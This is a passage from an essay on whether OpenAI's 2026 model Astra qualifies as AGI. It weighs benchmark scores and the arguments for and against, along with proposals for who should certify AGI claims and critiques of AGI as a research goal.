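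One item on the society's list, unlike most of the others, has a pass mark. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage chose ten very different tasks and agreed that a system completing at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. An 80% rule is as arbitrary as a 90% one, but they set it in advance, so neither can easily change it after seeing a result. Marcus referred to these tasks in his reply to Huang.

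OpenAI's own results for Astra suggest that its abilities are uneven. AGI Society quotes 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These percentages aren't directly comparable, since 41% on a very hard test may be better than most people would score. Results reported under the same test name can also differ. OpenAI gave Astra 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which matches neither the pass rate nor the overall score on Snorkel AI's leaderboard for version 1.1.

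AGI Society also warns against crediting one system with another's work. Within days of Brockman's remarks, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations that describe flowing liquids. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it. The proof is therefore much weaker evidence about whether Astra is AGI than about OpenAI's research.

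### The case that general intelligence is already here

Four academics at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* in 2026 that current language models are already AGI. They are the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and the philosopher David Danks. Erika Johnson, who summarised the article for the university, describes three tiers of increasingly demanding evidence:

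- The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert tier requires gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

Chen and his colleagues think the leading models have reached the first two tiers. The evidence for the first tier is strong. In a Turing test that other researchers at the university ran in 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they recognised the real humans as human.

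Chen and his colleagues argue mainly from what we require of people. No individual knows everything or can do every mental task, and even experts make mistakes in their own fields. People have false memories and biases, and we still consider them intelligent, so the paper argues that occasionally making things up shouldn't disqualify a machine. It says lacking a body shouldn't either, since Stephen Hawking did physics while communicating almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Chen and his colleagues conclude that if these standards are right for people, it is inconsistent to demand more of a machine. They also regard autonomy and profitability as separate from intelligence, which would make OpenAI's charter definition a poor one.

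Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, reaches the same conclusion for a different reason.

He calls language an "AGI-complete" task. Predicting the next word well takes a lot of knowledge about the world as well as grammar, so a model that masters it can attempt almost any request. He thinks this was true even of the first large language models, which were barely articulate.

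The San Diego argument is persuasive against anyone who demands perfection, but it is weaker as evidence of expert-level generality because its expert tier relies heavily on a model's best results. Under DeepMind's rule, a gold medal in mathematics can't make up for poor results elsewhere, such as GPT-5's zero for storing new memories. Chen and his colleagues could correctly reply that a person with amnesia is still intelligent, but they named the tier "expert", and an employer wouldn't call that person an expert at most jobs.

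### The case against

Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects to the way models learn. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have and would still learn and reason better. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 partly address his objection, since it learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most testers, but they don't address his complaint about the enormous amount of text and computing power used to train it.

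Ben Goertzel, who helped to establish the field, finds that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. This is one user's impression, and matching a capable person at many tasks would already be a high level on most scales. Marcus argues that language models are flawed imitators. He also argued in 2025 that the gains from more data and computing power had begun to fade, but that now looks doubtful. Scores on a new kind of test rose from under 1% to 62.7% within months, which is hard to reconcile with a general slowdown, although more data or computing power may not have caused the rise.

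A better argument against the claim is that Astra's supporters haven't shown that its abilities are broad enough. Walsh is confident that people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson thinks the public evidence can't establish that Astra is AGI, because AGI has no stable definition to test the evidence against. Her point applies equally to confident claims that Astra isn't AGI.

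In November 2026, OpenAI published a test of breadth across everyday tasks, which it built after surveying 4,000 users. TRT Haber's *OpenAI yapay zekanın gündelik insan görevlerindeki başarı sonuçlarını açıkladı* reports that Astra scored 80% overall, compared with 49.3% for GPT-5.2. Astra scored 93.1% for finding a nursery after a family's move and 98% for coordinating volunteers before a flood. Mathematics tests leave out ordinary tasks like these, so the improvement is meaningful. To turn these scores into a capability level, OpenAI would need to compare Astra with people who did the same tasks.

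The same month, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi describes it as having very high intelligence but very low wisdom, because it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants. OpenAI's Noam Brown claimed that it surpasses top human intelligence "in some domains", a much narrower claim than Brockman's. No formal declaration of AGI seems to have followed by December.

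### Who should certify a level?

A certifier needs a definition of AGI, and a certificate that omits it would be worthless. Aguilera Briones used several families of definitions to test the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on levels, psychological tests or the efficiency of learning did not, and an economic definition was inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing workers. He chose and scored the definitions himself, so others might reach different verdicts.

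Developers know their systems best and can test them before anyone else. They also decide which results to announce, and they gain from a favourable verdict. In September, OpenAI no longer had a contract that rewarded a declaration of AGI, but a declaration could still bring it publicity and make investors more enthusiastic.

A contract panel like the one agreed in 2025 would have reduced the developer's control. But it was meant to settle a question between two companies, and the public could not have challenged secret criteria. The panel also could have acted only after OpenAI declared that it had built AGI, so it could not have verified a system that OpenAI did not announce.

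In 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an outside body to test AI models. It would be modeled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. According to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI*, AI companies would provide most of the money, but independent experts would dominate the board. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Later, the most powerful models would have to pass its tests before entering the US market. The body would update its benchmarks every quarter and could coordinate a slowdown in development.

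Hassabis's body would test for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks or help with biological weapons, and for signs of deception. It would not decide whether a model was AGI. Putting safety tests first is sensible, because a model can be dangerous without being very general. But the body could also measure general ability, using private tasks, human baselines and a published rule for combining the results.

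The obvious weakness is funding from AI companies. A fixed levy that companies couldn't withdraw after a bad result would help, as would a rule requiring the body to publish every result. ARC Prize's handling of Astra is a modest example of what an outside tester can do. It published both scores and refused to draw the same conclusion as OpenAI's president.

### Should researchers stop aiming for AGI?

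Some researchers would abandon the question altogether. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the term makes it harder to choose good goals. They describe six traps:

- Illusion of consensus: people use the same word and assume they agree about what it means.
- Supercharging bad science: a vague goal leads to vague hypotheses, which no experiment can refute.
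- Presuming value-neutrality: researchers present choices about which abilities matter as purely technical.
- Goal lottery: money, fashion or luck determines the goal, instead of its merits.
- Generality debt: developers put off decisions about what a system is for by promising that it will do everything.
- Normalised exclusion: the field leaves out people and disciplines that should have a say in its goals.

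Several of these fit the events of September 2026. Brockman and Huang used the same word without a shared definition, and OpenAI's charter prioritizes economic value, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider unjustified. They are also wary of ARC's tests, because a famous benchmark encourages companies to chase the top score. They recommend setting more specific goals, pursuing a variety of approaches and including more communities.

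Graded levels address part of this criticism. Others can test the claim that a system is at the 90th percentile of skilled adults on eight listed tasks, and that claim doesn't depend on what "general" means. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves credit Morris and colleagues with avoiding the illusion of consensus by openly examining the disagreements between definitions.

But a scale doesn't establish which tasks should be on the list or why a higher level is worth pursuing. A company could climb from Level 2 to Level 3 by improving at office work while neglecting care for elderly people, and this would count as progress. Choosing tasks and goals depends on what people value, so testers can't settle these choices by collecting more data. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues propose that if the field needs a single goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings. That is a better aim than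 AGI, but even harder to measure. Their call for several specific goals is more useful, because a hospital can test whether a system reduces missed diagnoses without anyone first deciding whether the system is generally intelligent.
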